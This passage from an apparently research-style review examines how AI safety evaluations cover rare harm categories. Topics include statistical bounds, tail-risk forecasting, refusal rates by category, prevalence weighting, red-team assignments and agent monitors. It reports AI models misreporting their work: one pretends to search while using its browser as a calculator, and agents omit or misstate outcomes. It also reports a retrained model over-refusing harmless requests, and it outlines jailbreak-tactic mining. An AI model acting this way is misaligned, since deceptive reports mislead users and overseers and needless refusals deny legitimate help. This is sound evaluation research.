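They used SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. A language model described the concrete failures it found in 1,033 sessions with low success scores, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into 538 categories. They then drew sessions at random from a pool of 4,961. Because they knew the whole pool, they could calculate the true unseen share at every step. This share began at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%.

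Testers usually want to check their results as they go and stop when they look good enough. Doing so makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. The new method gives a bound that remains valid however often the testers check.

It works like a series of bets that the unseen share is below some level u. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and multiplies the total by 1 + u after each test without a new kind of failure, or by u after a test with one. If the unseen share is really u or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If u is 10%, reaching $20 takes 32 tests in a row without a new kind of failure, compared with 29 for an ordinary bound that testers check only once. Each new kind of failure adds about 24 tests. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and starting times.

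On SWE-Chat, the bound held throughout 97.3% of trials and was tighter than two bounds based on Good-Turing. But Li, Hays and colleagues needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the unseen share was below 10%.

Testers can also sample some tasks more often than users request them, if they know by how much. They then weight each result by the task's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. A category with 0.1% of real use and 2% of the tests would get a weight of 0.05. Weighting would let a top-down team correct for its even spread of prompts, though the team would need good estimates of how common each category is in real use. Weighting can't correct for a category that the tests omit, because that would mean dividing by zero.

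The method also does not account for severity. An unseen share of 0.1% could consist only of harmless mistakes, or it could include a catastrophe. The researchers note that no sampling method can rule out an extremely unlikely event that would cause unlimited harm.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some failures are rare because a model only occasionally replies harmfully to a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave a single reply to each, always using its most likely next word. It gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when 10,000 replies were randomly sampled per request.

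With so many attempts, even rare errors by the judge model add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once. These errors probably don't explain most of the result, though, because the same test flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

To avoid sampling thousands of replies, the researchers used importance sampling. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. For example, if a harmful reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original and a 1 in 10 chance in the less safe version, each occurrence counts as 0.001. The reply would appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the less safe version, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. It would usually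 not appear at all in 500 samples from the original.

This method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. So more replies to the same ten prompts improve the estimate for those prompts, but they can't replace a wider range of prompts in the category.

Work on even rarer outputs is at an earlier stage. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, showed that importance sampling and extrapolation from a model's internal calculations both did better than plain sampling in small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They split a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, an event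 with a 1 in 10 million chance can be split into seven steps with a 1 in 10 chance each. Some older methods estimated the probability of such rare events as exactly zero, which could falsely reassure a safety team. Both studies estimated probabilities for single words or word fragments rather than harmful replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a small sample of prompts to predict the worst result among many more. They measured each prompt's probability p of drawing a harmful reply, converted it to the score −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line shows how the highest score rises as the number of prompts grows.

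For example, suppose the worst 1% of prompts have a failure probability of at least 1 in a million, and the worst 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

The researchers tested this on model-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts were badly wrong. About a third were too low.

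The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. It can forecast a worse failure on a subject already in the sample, but not a missing category.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead sampled real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared their predictions with the actual rates after release.

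Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but the largest error was 21-fold. That error was for the model using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was forecast to happen 1.7 times per 100,000 replies but happened 35.2 times. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. However, they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

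The team also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real use after release, and found none. It calculated that the search should have found any new kind that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. The calculation assumes that the automated search never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more.

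A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but testers would first need to know which conversations are risky. Old conversations also can't reveal failures that depend on a feature only the new model has.

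## Do models fail in the rarely tested categories, and how should those count?

Models fail often in some rarely tested categories but do well in others. A high failure rate isn't always a fault, because for some requests, people disagree about whether a model should refuse.

### Uneven scores in early open models

Zhang and colleagues tested six small open models from 2023 on 24,250 of HARM's questions. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had red-teamed and trained for safety, had the highest overall score, 87. It scored 96 on crime but 76 on environmental and social ethics.

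The researchers suggest, but did not test, that such differences come from the data used for each model's alignment, the later training that makes it helpful and safe. Their results allow a rough check because Alpaca, which had no safety training, started from the same base model as Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column shows the share of the gap between Alpaca's score and a perfect 100 that Llama-2-7B-Chat closed.

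| Category | Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Distance made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical but legal behaviour | 43.3 | 97.0 | 95% |
| Crime and illegality | 37.0 | 96.5 | 94% |
| Harm to oneself or others | 57.2 | 91.4 | 80% |
| Privacy | 44.0 | 86.1 | 75% |
| Bias and fairness | 75.5 | 89.2 | 56% |
| High-stakes professional advice | 63.9 | 78.4 | 40% |
| Misinformation | 67.1 | 79.3 | 37% |
| Environmental and social ethics | 66.0 | 76.2 | 30% |

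We would expect this pattern if most of Meta's safety examples concerned crime and other obvious wrongdoing. But the scoring could also have produced it. Each category had its own scoring instructions, so the scores of 76 on environmental ethics and 96 on crime aren't on the same scale. The judge may rarely have given full marks to any answer on a disputed environmental question.

Comparing models within one category avoids that problem. Zephyr-7B-beta, another of the six, scored higher than Llama-2-7B-Chat on misinformation (84 to 79) but lower on crime (66 to 96). Anyone who saw only the overall scores, 76 for Zephyr and 87 for Llama, would choose Llama for every purpose.

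The researchers came close to testing their explanation when they retrained Zephyr. They paired 3,808 questions that it had answered badly with better answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, and mixed these pairs into about 62,000 other training examples. Zephyr became much safer overall, but the researchers did not report whether its weakest categories improved most. The retrained model also refused 40 of 250 harmless requests in a separate test, up from 7.

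### Refusals by topic

Xie and colleagues gave SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics, to 56 models. On average, the models complied with 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Most models readily gave legal advice, a topic that few earlier datasets covered.

AIR-Bench produced a similar result. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, whose overall refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%. The models were least likely to refuse requests for political persuasion, automated decision-making, and advice in regulated industries such as medicine, finance and law. Automated decision-making was also missing from all three older benchmarks the team had audited, so testing with those benchmarks would not have revealed the high failure rate in that category.

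Models don't always fail in rarely tested categories. Self-harm was scarce in the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues sorted, yet models reliably refuse self-harm requests. Yu and colleagues list AIR-Bench refusal rates for 20 models in four areas (self-harm, hate, sexual content, and violence and extremism), and self-harm had the highest refusal rate for 15 of the models. Developers have their own training data and tests, so they may give a topic plenty of attention even if it is scarce in public datasets.

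Refusal is also a crude measure of how safely a model handles self-harm prompts. Refusing to describe methods of suicide is right, but cutting off a lonely or despairing user may make things worse. AIR-Bench's score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Models also fail on some specific risks within categories that look safe. They refused hate speech more consistently than any other category, and all of them rejected most requests for hate speech about age. But many often complied when the target was people's genetic information, gender or occupation. In the category for suicide and self-injury, models were generally less likely to refuse requests about cutting than about suicide or eating disorders. Each specific risk had about 18 prompts, many of them rewordings, so any one model's refusal rate is imprecise. Still, these results support the case for a detailed taxonomy, because a category's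 average doesn't show these differences.

### Weak safeguards or different rules?

A low refusal rate can mean that developers neglected to build safeguards for a category, or that they considered the requests acceptable. These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as with legal advice. Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all ten of SORRY-Bench's requests for it, while most other models answered. Some people would say that Gemini was safer, and others that it withheld useful information from people who can't afford a lawyer.

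In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused all ten requests. Refusal was therefore possible in almost every category, and much of the variation between models must come from how developers trained them. This doesn't show whether the developers intended those differences.

A developer's published rules can help determine whether a model's answer should count as a failure. Earlier GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models mostly refused to give advice on adult topics, but GPT-4o mostly gave it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, was published in May 2024 and allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. GPT-4o still refused all ten requests for explicit sexual content. It appears to have followed OpenAI's policy as intended, so scoring the advice as a safety failure would be misleading.

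A model's behaviour can also match its developer's rules by coincidence. Zeng and colleagues found that two newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests about military matters, and they link this to OpenAI dropping its specific military rules. The policy change can't be the whole explanation, because one of those versions came out in November 2023, two months before the rules changed. Refusals also fell in general, from above 60% to below 40% across the categories that OpenAI's policy named.

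When a company's own policy names a risk but its model rarely refuses requests in that category, neglect is a more plausible explanation. Claude 3 models refused over 90% of requests in most categories that Anthropic's policy named, but under 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries. The low rate may have another explanation, because AIR-Bench gives no credit for a helpful answer with a warning, and a policy about professional advice may call for care rather than refusal. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the company could fix the mismatch by changing either the model or the policy. They also note that the benchmark tests the model alone, although in practice a person may check its decisions.

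This objection applies less to HARM's scores, because its professional advice category covers how reliable the model is and whether it warns users not to rely on it too much. A careful answer could therefore get full marks. Llama-2-7B-Chat still scored only 78, which suggests that some of the weakness in advice is real.

Disagreement over rules is a poor explanation for the gaps within hate speech, because hardly anyone thinks a model should refuse to write abuse about old people but agree to write it about people with a genetic condition. Neglect is a more likely explanation, though some of the requests may have been milder than others.

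### Frontier models in 2026

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, collected over 80,000 harmful texts from 23 more recent models, including versions of DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Kimi. The set included no Claude models, and its GPT and Gemini models were smaller, cheaper versions. The taxonomy has 15 categories and 57 subcategories. All 23 models wrote texts for one subcategory in each category, and nine of them covered all 57 subcategories.

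The researchers asked each model to prepare test cases for a classifier that detects some kind of harmful text. Each case needed a request, a safe reply and an unsafe reply, and the model chose the scenarios itself. All 23 models produced harmful material in all 15 categories, even though the researchers did not try to trick them with adversarial prompts.

The harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, is the average of two measures. The first is the text's harmfulness rating from StrongREJECT, an automatic scorer. The second is how often a judge model rated the text more harmful than another model's text in the same category.

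| Model | More harmful category | Less harmful category |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | Help with jailbreaks, 0.87 | Copyright, 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | Financial scams, 0.91 | Dehumanising language, 0.47 |

Unlike refusal rates, these profiles describe how harmful a model's text was when it complied with a request. Half of the score comes from comparisons with the other models. If all 23 models were equally dangerous on scams, each would win about half its comparisons, so that half of the score would look average. The profiles are therefore better for showing where a model stands out than for finding categories in which every model is weak.

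People may also disagree about whether these results count as failures, since writing unsafe examples for a safety classifier is legitimate work. That justification is much weaker when an example contains working instructions for something dangerous, because labeling them "unsafe" doesn't make them harmless.

Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write more than 5,000 texts about hatred of protected groups. After about 3,000, it mostly recombined earlier themes. They then had GPT-5.5 list 100 topics that the model had not covered, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid texts on all 100. The validity checks covered format, length and repetition, but not how harmful the texts were. Refusal therefore doesn't explain why those topics were missing from the freely generated texts, though a tester who saw only those texts could easily have thought it did.

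Developers also report safety results by policy area in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 in evaluations of its usage policy, child safety, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless replies to single harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless ones. Reporting both rates is sensible because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's results as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

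The categories in these cards change over time, which makes overall scores hard to compare. Anthropic updated its tracking and surveillance tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added a category for illegal drugs and separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of that model's card. Mythos Preview gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.2% for Opus 4.6.

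If the older figure comes from the older categories, part of that drop could come from adding the new category. Suppose there were 15 equal categories, each with a failure rate of 0.8%. Adding a sixteenth with a rate of 22.6% would raise the average to 2.16%, which is Mythos Preview's failure rate, even if nothing else had changed. A model may therefore look less safe than before because its team started testing a neglected category.

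### The case for equal weights

Xie and colleagues give all 44 topics the same weight. They argue that failures on neglected topics, such as self-harm, can be as serious as failures on the usual ones. Equal weights require no data about users or estimate of damage, and they stop a common topic from dominating the score.

The result still depends on how the taxonomy divides harms and which topics it includes. Five of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics concern potentially unqualified advice. A model that gave all such advice and refused everything else would comply with 50 of the 440 requests, or 11.4%. It would score worse than Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5, which both complied with less than 10% of requests, even though many people would consider the advice acceptable.

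Xie and colleagues therefore let users leave out categories they consider permissible. This also helps to distinguish risks that a model's developers neglected from those where they disagree with the benchmark's rules. If a model scores much better without the disputed categories, much of its apparent weakness came from that disagreement. Publishing both scores would let readers judge for themselves.

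### Weighting by prevalence

To weight failures by prevalence, Yu and colleagues make this calculation for each category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They took the refusal rates from AIR-Bench and the prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT models and visitors to a free website. Their worked example is Claude 3 Haiku, but the table in their main text gives the wrong results for violence and sexual content. Violence has a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.79%. Multiplying the prevalence by the share of prompts not refused (0.194) gives 0.15%, but the table lists 1.15%. Sexual content has a refusal rate of 0.848 and a prevalence of 5.93%, so the result should be 0.90%, but the table lists 0.12%.

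The refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence have been swapped, but the prevalences are in the right rows. The prevalences match those in *WildChat*, and the appendix by Yu and colleagues lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. Swapping the prevalences instead would reproduce both printed results but contradict *WildChat* and the appendix. The corrected figures are as follows.

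| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Failures per million requests | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 11,504 | 90.0% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1,201 | 9.4% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 | 0.5% |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 | 0.1% |

After the correction, sexual content leads to far more exposure than the other categories, and almost ten times as much as violence, which the main text wrongly ranks first by a wide margin.

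This is more useful than an equally weighted average for a company that wants to know what its users will see. It can also change which model looks safer. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Llama 3 8B in three of the four categories, but less often for sexual content.

| Failure rate | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 17.2% | 20.7% |
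| Sexual content | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Average with equal weights | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Failures per million requests | 20,000 | 13,700 |

Opus is safer than Llama when the categories are weighted equally, but less safe when they are weighted by prevalence. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves model rankings, which is true within a single category but not for the total across categories.

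The weights are uncertain. The website behind *WildChat* needed no account, and links to it circulated on Reddit. *WildChat* notes that anonymity may have attracted more toxic requests, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users dominate the collection. For example, 211 people sent one popular prompt for sexual stories 3,903 times, or about 18 times each on average. In ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to publish, the same moderation tool flagged 0.08% as sexual and 0.06% as violent. With those weights, sexual content would count only slightly more than violence.

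The calculation also assumes that a model fails as often on ordinary requests as on AIR-Bench's prompts, and that each category covers the same content in the benchmark and the moderation tool. A user's request for a love scene and a benchmark prompt for illegal pornography could both count as sexual content. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is biased and present the numbers as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of risk.

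### How prevalence weights hide rare harms

If Claude 3 Haiku stopped refusing self-harm requests altogether, its total would rise by 489 failures per million requests, or 3.8%. Refusing one more percentage point of sexual requests would lower the total by 593. With both changes, the model's overall score would improve even though it complied with every self-harm request.

For catastrophic harms, the effect is stronger. If one request in ten million seeks help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that always helps adds only 0.1 failures per million requests, too few to notice beside Haiku's 12,785. The moderation categories in *WildChat* don't include such weapons, so a team that used only these categories would give them a weight of zero.

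Yu and colleagues suggest two ways to use prevalence. A benchmark could draw its prompts in proportion to real use, or it could report calibrated frequencies next to the raw rates. The first option would again leave rare categories with few prompts. Of 1,000 prompts divided this way among the four categories, 858 would concern sexual content and only seven self-harm. The second option would still show the failure rate for every category.

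Prevalence can also change in response to the model. People share prompts that work, and *WildChat* found many exact copies of jailbreak prompts circulating online. A request may be rare today because models refuse it, and become common once users learn that a new model complies. Weights based on old conversations would then be too low for the category in which the new model is weak.

### Weighting by severity

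In their appendix, Yu and colleagues accept that a rare catastrophe may matter more than a frequent minor harm, so they also multiply by severity. This solves the problem in principle, but it requires severity ratings. Of the 210 benchmarks in their review, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the levels on earlier research, industry standards or published policies. Many use scales such as 1 to 5 without explaining how much worse a 4 is than a 2.

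The choice can determine which model ranks as safer. If a harmful reply does equal damage in the three categories other than self-harm, Llama 3 8B ranks as safer than Claude 3 Opus unless a harmful reply about self-harm does more than about 160 times as much damage as one of the others. Reasonable people could choose a figure above or below that.

Yu and colleagues use copyright as an example because severity is easier to measure in money. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests (0.6%) by the share of conversations with a common jailbreak prompt (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million requests a year and damages of $31,591. The product is about $13,800 a year, which they round to roughly $10,000. The 1% is a stand-in, since they had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright.

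The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can raise a great deal. Their figures imply that awards within two standard deviations range from $345 to $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, which would raise the expected loss to around $180,000 a year. So even within one category, using the typical award to measure severity can leave out most of the risk.

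Their second example concerns teenagers in the United States who discuss mental health with chatbots. They took severity from a clinical scale and had experts convert its four levels to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. For suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for the GPT model, mostly because its platform had 59% of use and Claude's had 3%. That total could help a health agency decide which company to contact first, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots would do better to compare their replies instead.

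Severity matters most for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to build a weapon can keep trying until a model helps, so the average user's behaviour is a poor measure of the danger. With a weighted total, a model can still offset such a failure by refusing more requests for insults, and the weight needed to prevent this is largely a guess. A developer can avoid guessing by setting a separate limit for the most dangerous categories and requiring a model to meet it regardless of its average score.

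## Can the two approaches be combined?

Ganguli and colleagues suspected in 2022 that a mixture of free writing and assigned topics might work best, and several teams have since built one. In most of these, the team decides in advance which harms to test but leaves something else open, such as the topic of the conversation. This gives the team good control over how many tests each harm gets. The team has to find new harms elsewhere, usually in records of what people and AI systems have done outside a test.

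### Giving people an assignment

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe an exercise at Google DeepMind in which a program wrote instructions for each conversation between a human red teamer and a chatbot. The instructions had up to five parts:

1. a rule from a content policy, which the red teamer had to make the chatbot break
2. how hard to push (low, medium or high)
3. a kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information
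4. a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
5. for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

The groups were defined by four racial or ethnic labels, three gender labels, and combinations such as Black women. The program controlled how many conversations each rule and group received, but the red teamers still had to invent the scenarios.

In January 2024, the red teamers produced 8,360 conversations, which averaged about 16 turns. Two annotators rated each one on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals and fact-checkers handled the rules in their fields.

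The conversations were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team could not recruit enough of them. So a quota for a rare category works only if the team can find people to fill it.

The even spread made it possible to show that the chatbot's behaviour towards a combination such as Asian women wasn't just the sum of its behaviour towards Asian people and towards women (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The chatbot was more likely to produce harmful text about some groups of non-white women. Free writing would probably have missed this, because a collection with only a handful of conversations about each combination could not have shown it.

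The team also had members of the targeted group write half of the attacks on that group, expecting these to be more realistic. These red teamers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other red teamers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their attacks could still have been more realistic, because a realistic attack can fail.

Matching made more difference to the ratings. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap too small to be conclusive. The paper's text gives a much larger gap for both rules combined, 45% against 30%, but its table lists 39% instead of 30%.

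### Did assignments widen coverage?

Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with three other sets: those from Anthropic's crowdworkers, those from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, and real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They mapped up to 4,000 conversations from each set together by similarity and divided the map into 20 clusters. Looking at the map, they judged that their set had comparably broad coverage and little clustering.

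The published counts allow a more exact check. The last column shows how much of each set falls into its three largest clusters.

| Set | Three largest clusters | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender bias; racism; medical topics | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; sexual and creative writing; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
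| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations; images and software; refusals and AI training | 55% |

By this measure, STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated than the crowdworkers' and clearly more concentrated than the contest's. But STAR's focused on subjects the team had chosen, while conversations in the other two exercises drifted towards subjects their organisers had not singled out. This is evidence that assignments give a team control over which subjects are tested, but not that they widen coverage overall.

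None of the three exercises closely matched what users complained about. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but only about 1% of STAR's and under 1% of the other two sets. Many of those complaints may have been about useless answers rather than dangerous ones. The clusters may also partly reflect differences in style between the chatbots, and STAR's red teamers, unlike real users, could not upload documents.

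Weidinger and colleagues say that the extra detail comes "at no additional cost". The claim is reasonable if it means one conversation can test a rule, a kind of use and a demographic group at the same time. The exercise was still expensive, with 313 participants, specialist annotators and at least two ratings per conversation. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates, but Weidinger's participants had no financial reason to do so because the team paid them for their time rather than per conversation.

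An assignment can also have only so many parts, because the red teamer has to keep them all in mind. The team used at most five. It tested only in English, recruited only in the United States, and specified only race and gender when it chose groups to target. Every assignment began with an existing rule, so none covered a harm that the policy left out.

### Letting old prompts correct a taxonomy

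Xie and colleagues chose which harms SORRY-Bench would test partly by reading prompts that did not fit their draft taxonomy. Each time GPT-4 had sorted the prompts from the ten older datasets, four of the researchers read everything it had put under "Others" and discussed whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They stopped when all four agreed that the taxonomy needed no more changes.

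However, sorting prompts could not reveal a harm absent from all ten datasets, because there would be no prompt about it to place under "Others". Automated decision-making may be an example. Zeng and colleagues found it in neither HarmBench nor HEx-PHI, which are both among the ten, though the other eight may have included it. A new harm could also be missed if GPT-4 assigned it to a familiar category. The researchers reviewed the prompts GPT-4 could not place, so they might never have seen a prompt about an unusual harm that GPT-4 labelled as fraud.

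After settling the taxonomy, the team wrote new prompts until every category had ten. Only 26 of the 440 finished prompts are identical to earlier ones. That count understates the overlap, because the team phrased every prompt as a command, and an old question reworded as a command no longer counts as identical. But a separate comparison of wording showed that a substantial proportion of the prompts were new or heavily altered.

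The team then varied the phrasing separately from the subject by rewriting all 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion and other languages, which added 8,800 prompts. All eight models tested fulfilled a larger share of requests when the prompts used technical terms, with increases of 8 to 19 percentage points. Six of the eight refused questions slightly more often than commands.

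Applying the same 20 changes to every category makes the categories easier to compare. If writers who choose their own methods tend to use persuasion for fraud and blunt questions for self-harm, a model may seem weaker on fraud only because the fraud attacks were better.

### Adding what recorded agents seldom do

A team that already has a collection can keep it unchanged and fill only the gaps. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a monitor that decides, before each action an AI agent takes, whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The additions were training examples, but a team could choose test cases the same way.

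The researchers started with recorded agent runs and had GPT-5.6 Luna label each violation in four ways: the rule broken (12 categories), the agent's mistake (10), the resulting harm (10) and the source of the pressure to misbehave (8). They then looked for categories with too few examples, and for categories in which the monitor made mistakes. For each target, they followed these steps:

1. A language model with an assigned speciality, such as security or operations, wrote a scenario.
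2. The model turned the scenario into a full unsafe run and a harmless twin. The two were identical up to the violation, where one detail differed, such as a permission or a recipient.
3. A reviewer, also a language model, checked that only one of the two broke the rules and that the labels were right.

This produced 512 pairs. The monitor's mistakes supplied the targets for 328 of them, and thinly covered categories supplied the other 184.

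Reporting faults, in which an agent misstates or omits an important outcome, grew 7.9-fold as a share of unsafe runs. The share of mistakes in tracking the current state grew 3.6-fold, and the share of failures in handling an incident grew 3.2-fold. These categories may still be small, since an eightfold rise from 0.5%, for example, would give only 4%.

Environmental harm stayed almost uncovered, even though it was one of the ten listed harms. Gu and colleagues don't explain why. The new scenarios covered twelve domains, such as finance, healthcare and robotics, but none devoted to farming, energy or waste, so the scenario writers may have had few obvious ways to include ecological damage. A minimum number of pairs for every category would have forced them to look for ways to include it.

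Gu and colleagues report that the monitor trained with the additions caught more violations and interrupted less harmless work than one trained without them. The smaller version of the finished monitor failed to intervene before the harm in 27.6% of unsafe runs and left 80.0% of safe runs undisturbed.

This improvement is harder to attribute to the better balance for two reasons. The 512 pairs amount to 1,024 runs, about a third of the 3,184 in the main training stage, so the monitor trained without them had much less data as well as a different mix. The results are also totals across all kinds of violation. The test benchmarks contained none of the generated runs, which makes the test fair, but if those benchmarks have few reporting faults, the totals would barely show whether the monitor had learned to catch them.

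### Looking for new attacks in chat logs

All three methods start from harms that somebody has already written down. Chat logs seem a promising place to look for other harms because the users had no instructions from a red team.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took 16,850 harmful prompts from two collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the full set and separated the basic request in each prompt from the tactics around it. It found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into about 5,700 clusters. Some of the tactics were new to the researchers, such as wrapping a harmful request in humour.

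A language model then combined these tactics with requests from HarmBench to create new attacks. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded at least once on 79.9% of requests, hardly more than the 78.6% for PAIR, an earlier automated method. It was better at finding several distinct attacks that worked. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five distinct successful attacks within 30 tries. The average of those five rates was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

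The gain was entirely in attack vectors, and the harms still came from HarmBench. GPT-4 had also extracted the basic requests from the logs, and clustering those in the same way might have revealed subjects that no benchmark covers.

Even then, harms that OpenAI's moderation tool or Llama Guard fails to detect would have been missing, because the researchers used both to select the prompts.

### Looking for new harms on Reddit

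Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, went looking for harms directly. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and had a language model pick out 575,000 that described harm from AI. They built the taxonomy without reference to any existing one:

1. The model extracted about five short concepts from a summary of each post, such as "API token leaks".
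2. It merged similar concepts in batches until about 43,000 remained.
3. The researchers ranked these by number of posts and gave the model the top 20,000, which it organised into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

Of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy compiled from expert work, the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. It also had entries that the MIT list lacked, including unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

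This is the clearest example in this report of a bottom-up method finding harms that a respected top-down list had left out. But the third step discarded more than half of the merged concepts because they were the least common, so the method is weakest at finding rare harms. The taxonomy covers some subjects only partly or not at all. For example, it does not explicitly mention weapons development. The posts did touch on some of these subjects, but too few people wrote about them for them to become categories.

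The filter probably missed more harm posts than the researchers reported. They checked 50 posts that it accepted and 50 that it rejected, and found 15 wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected. From this they calculated that it caught 97% of harm posts (35 out of 36). But it rejected about five million posts in all, and if one in 50 of those was a mistake, it missed about 100,000 harm posts and caught only about 80%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error.

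Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general population, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. People post about harms they notice and are willing to discuss. If an AI unfairly rejects someone's loan application, that person may never learn the reason, and someone who got an AI's help with a weapon is unlikely to complain about it online.

Some harms found this way also can't be turned into test cases. For example, grief over a discontinued companion chatbot results from a company's decision to end a service, which no prompt to the model can reproduce. A team could still test how a chatbot responds to a grieving user, but that is a related but different question.

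### Building tests from incidents

Incident reports describe harm that somebody considered serious enough to record. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reports about AI systems, kept 68 harmful conversations whose text was at least partly public, and derived ten categories from them. Misinformation accounted for more than a third of the incidents, and replies that lose track of the conversation made up about a tenth. Only 15% of incidents involved deliberate abuse, while flaws in the model caused 76%. Red-teaming collections mostly contain requests from people who want something harmful, so testers may learn little from them about the failures that most often make the news.

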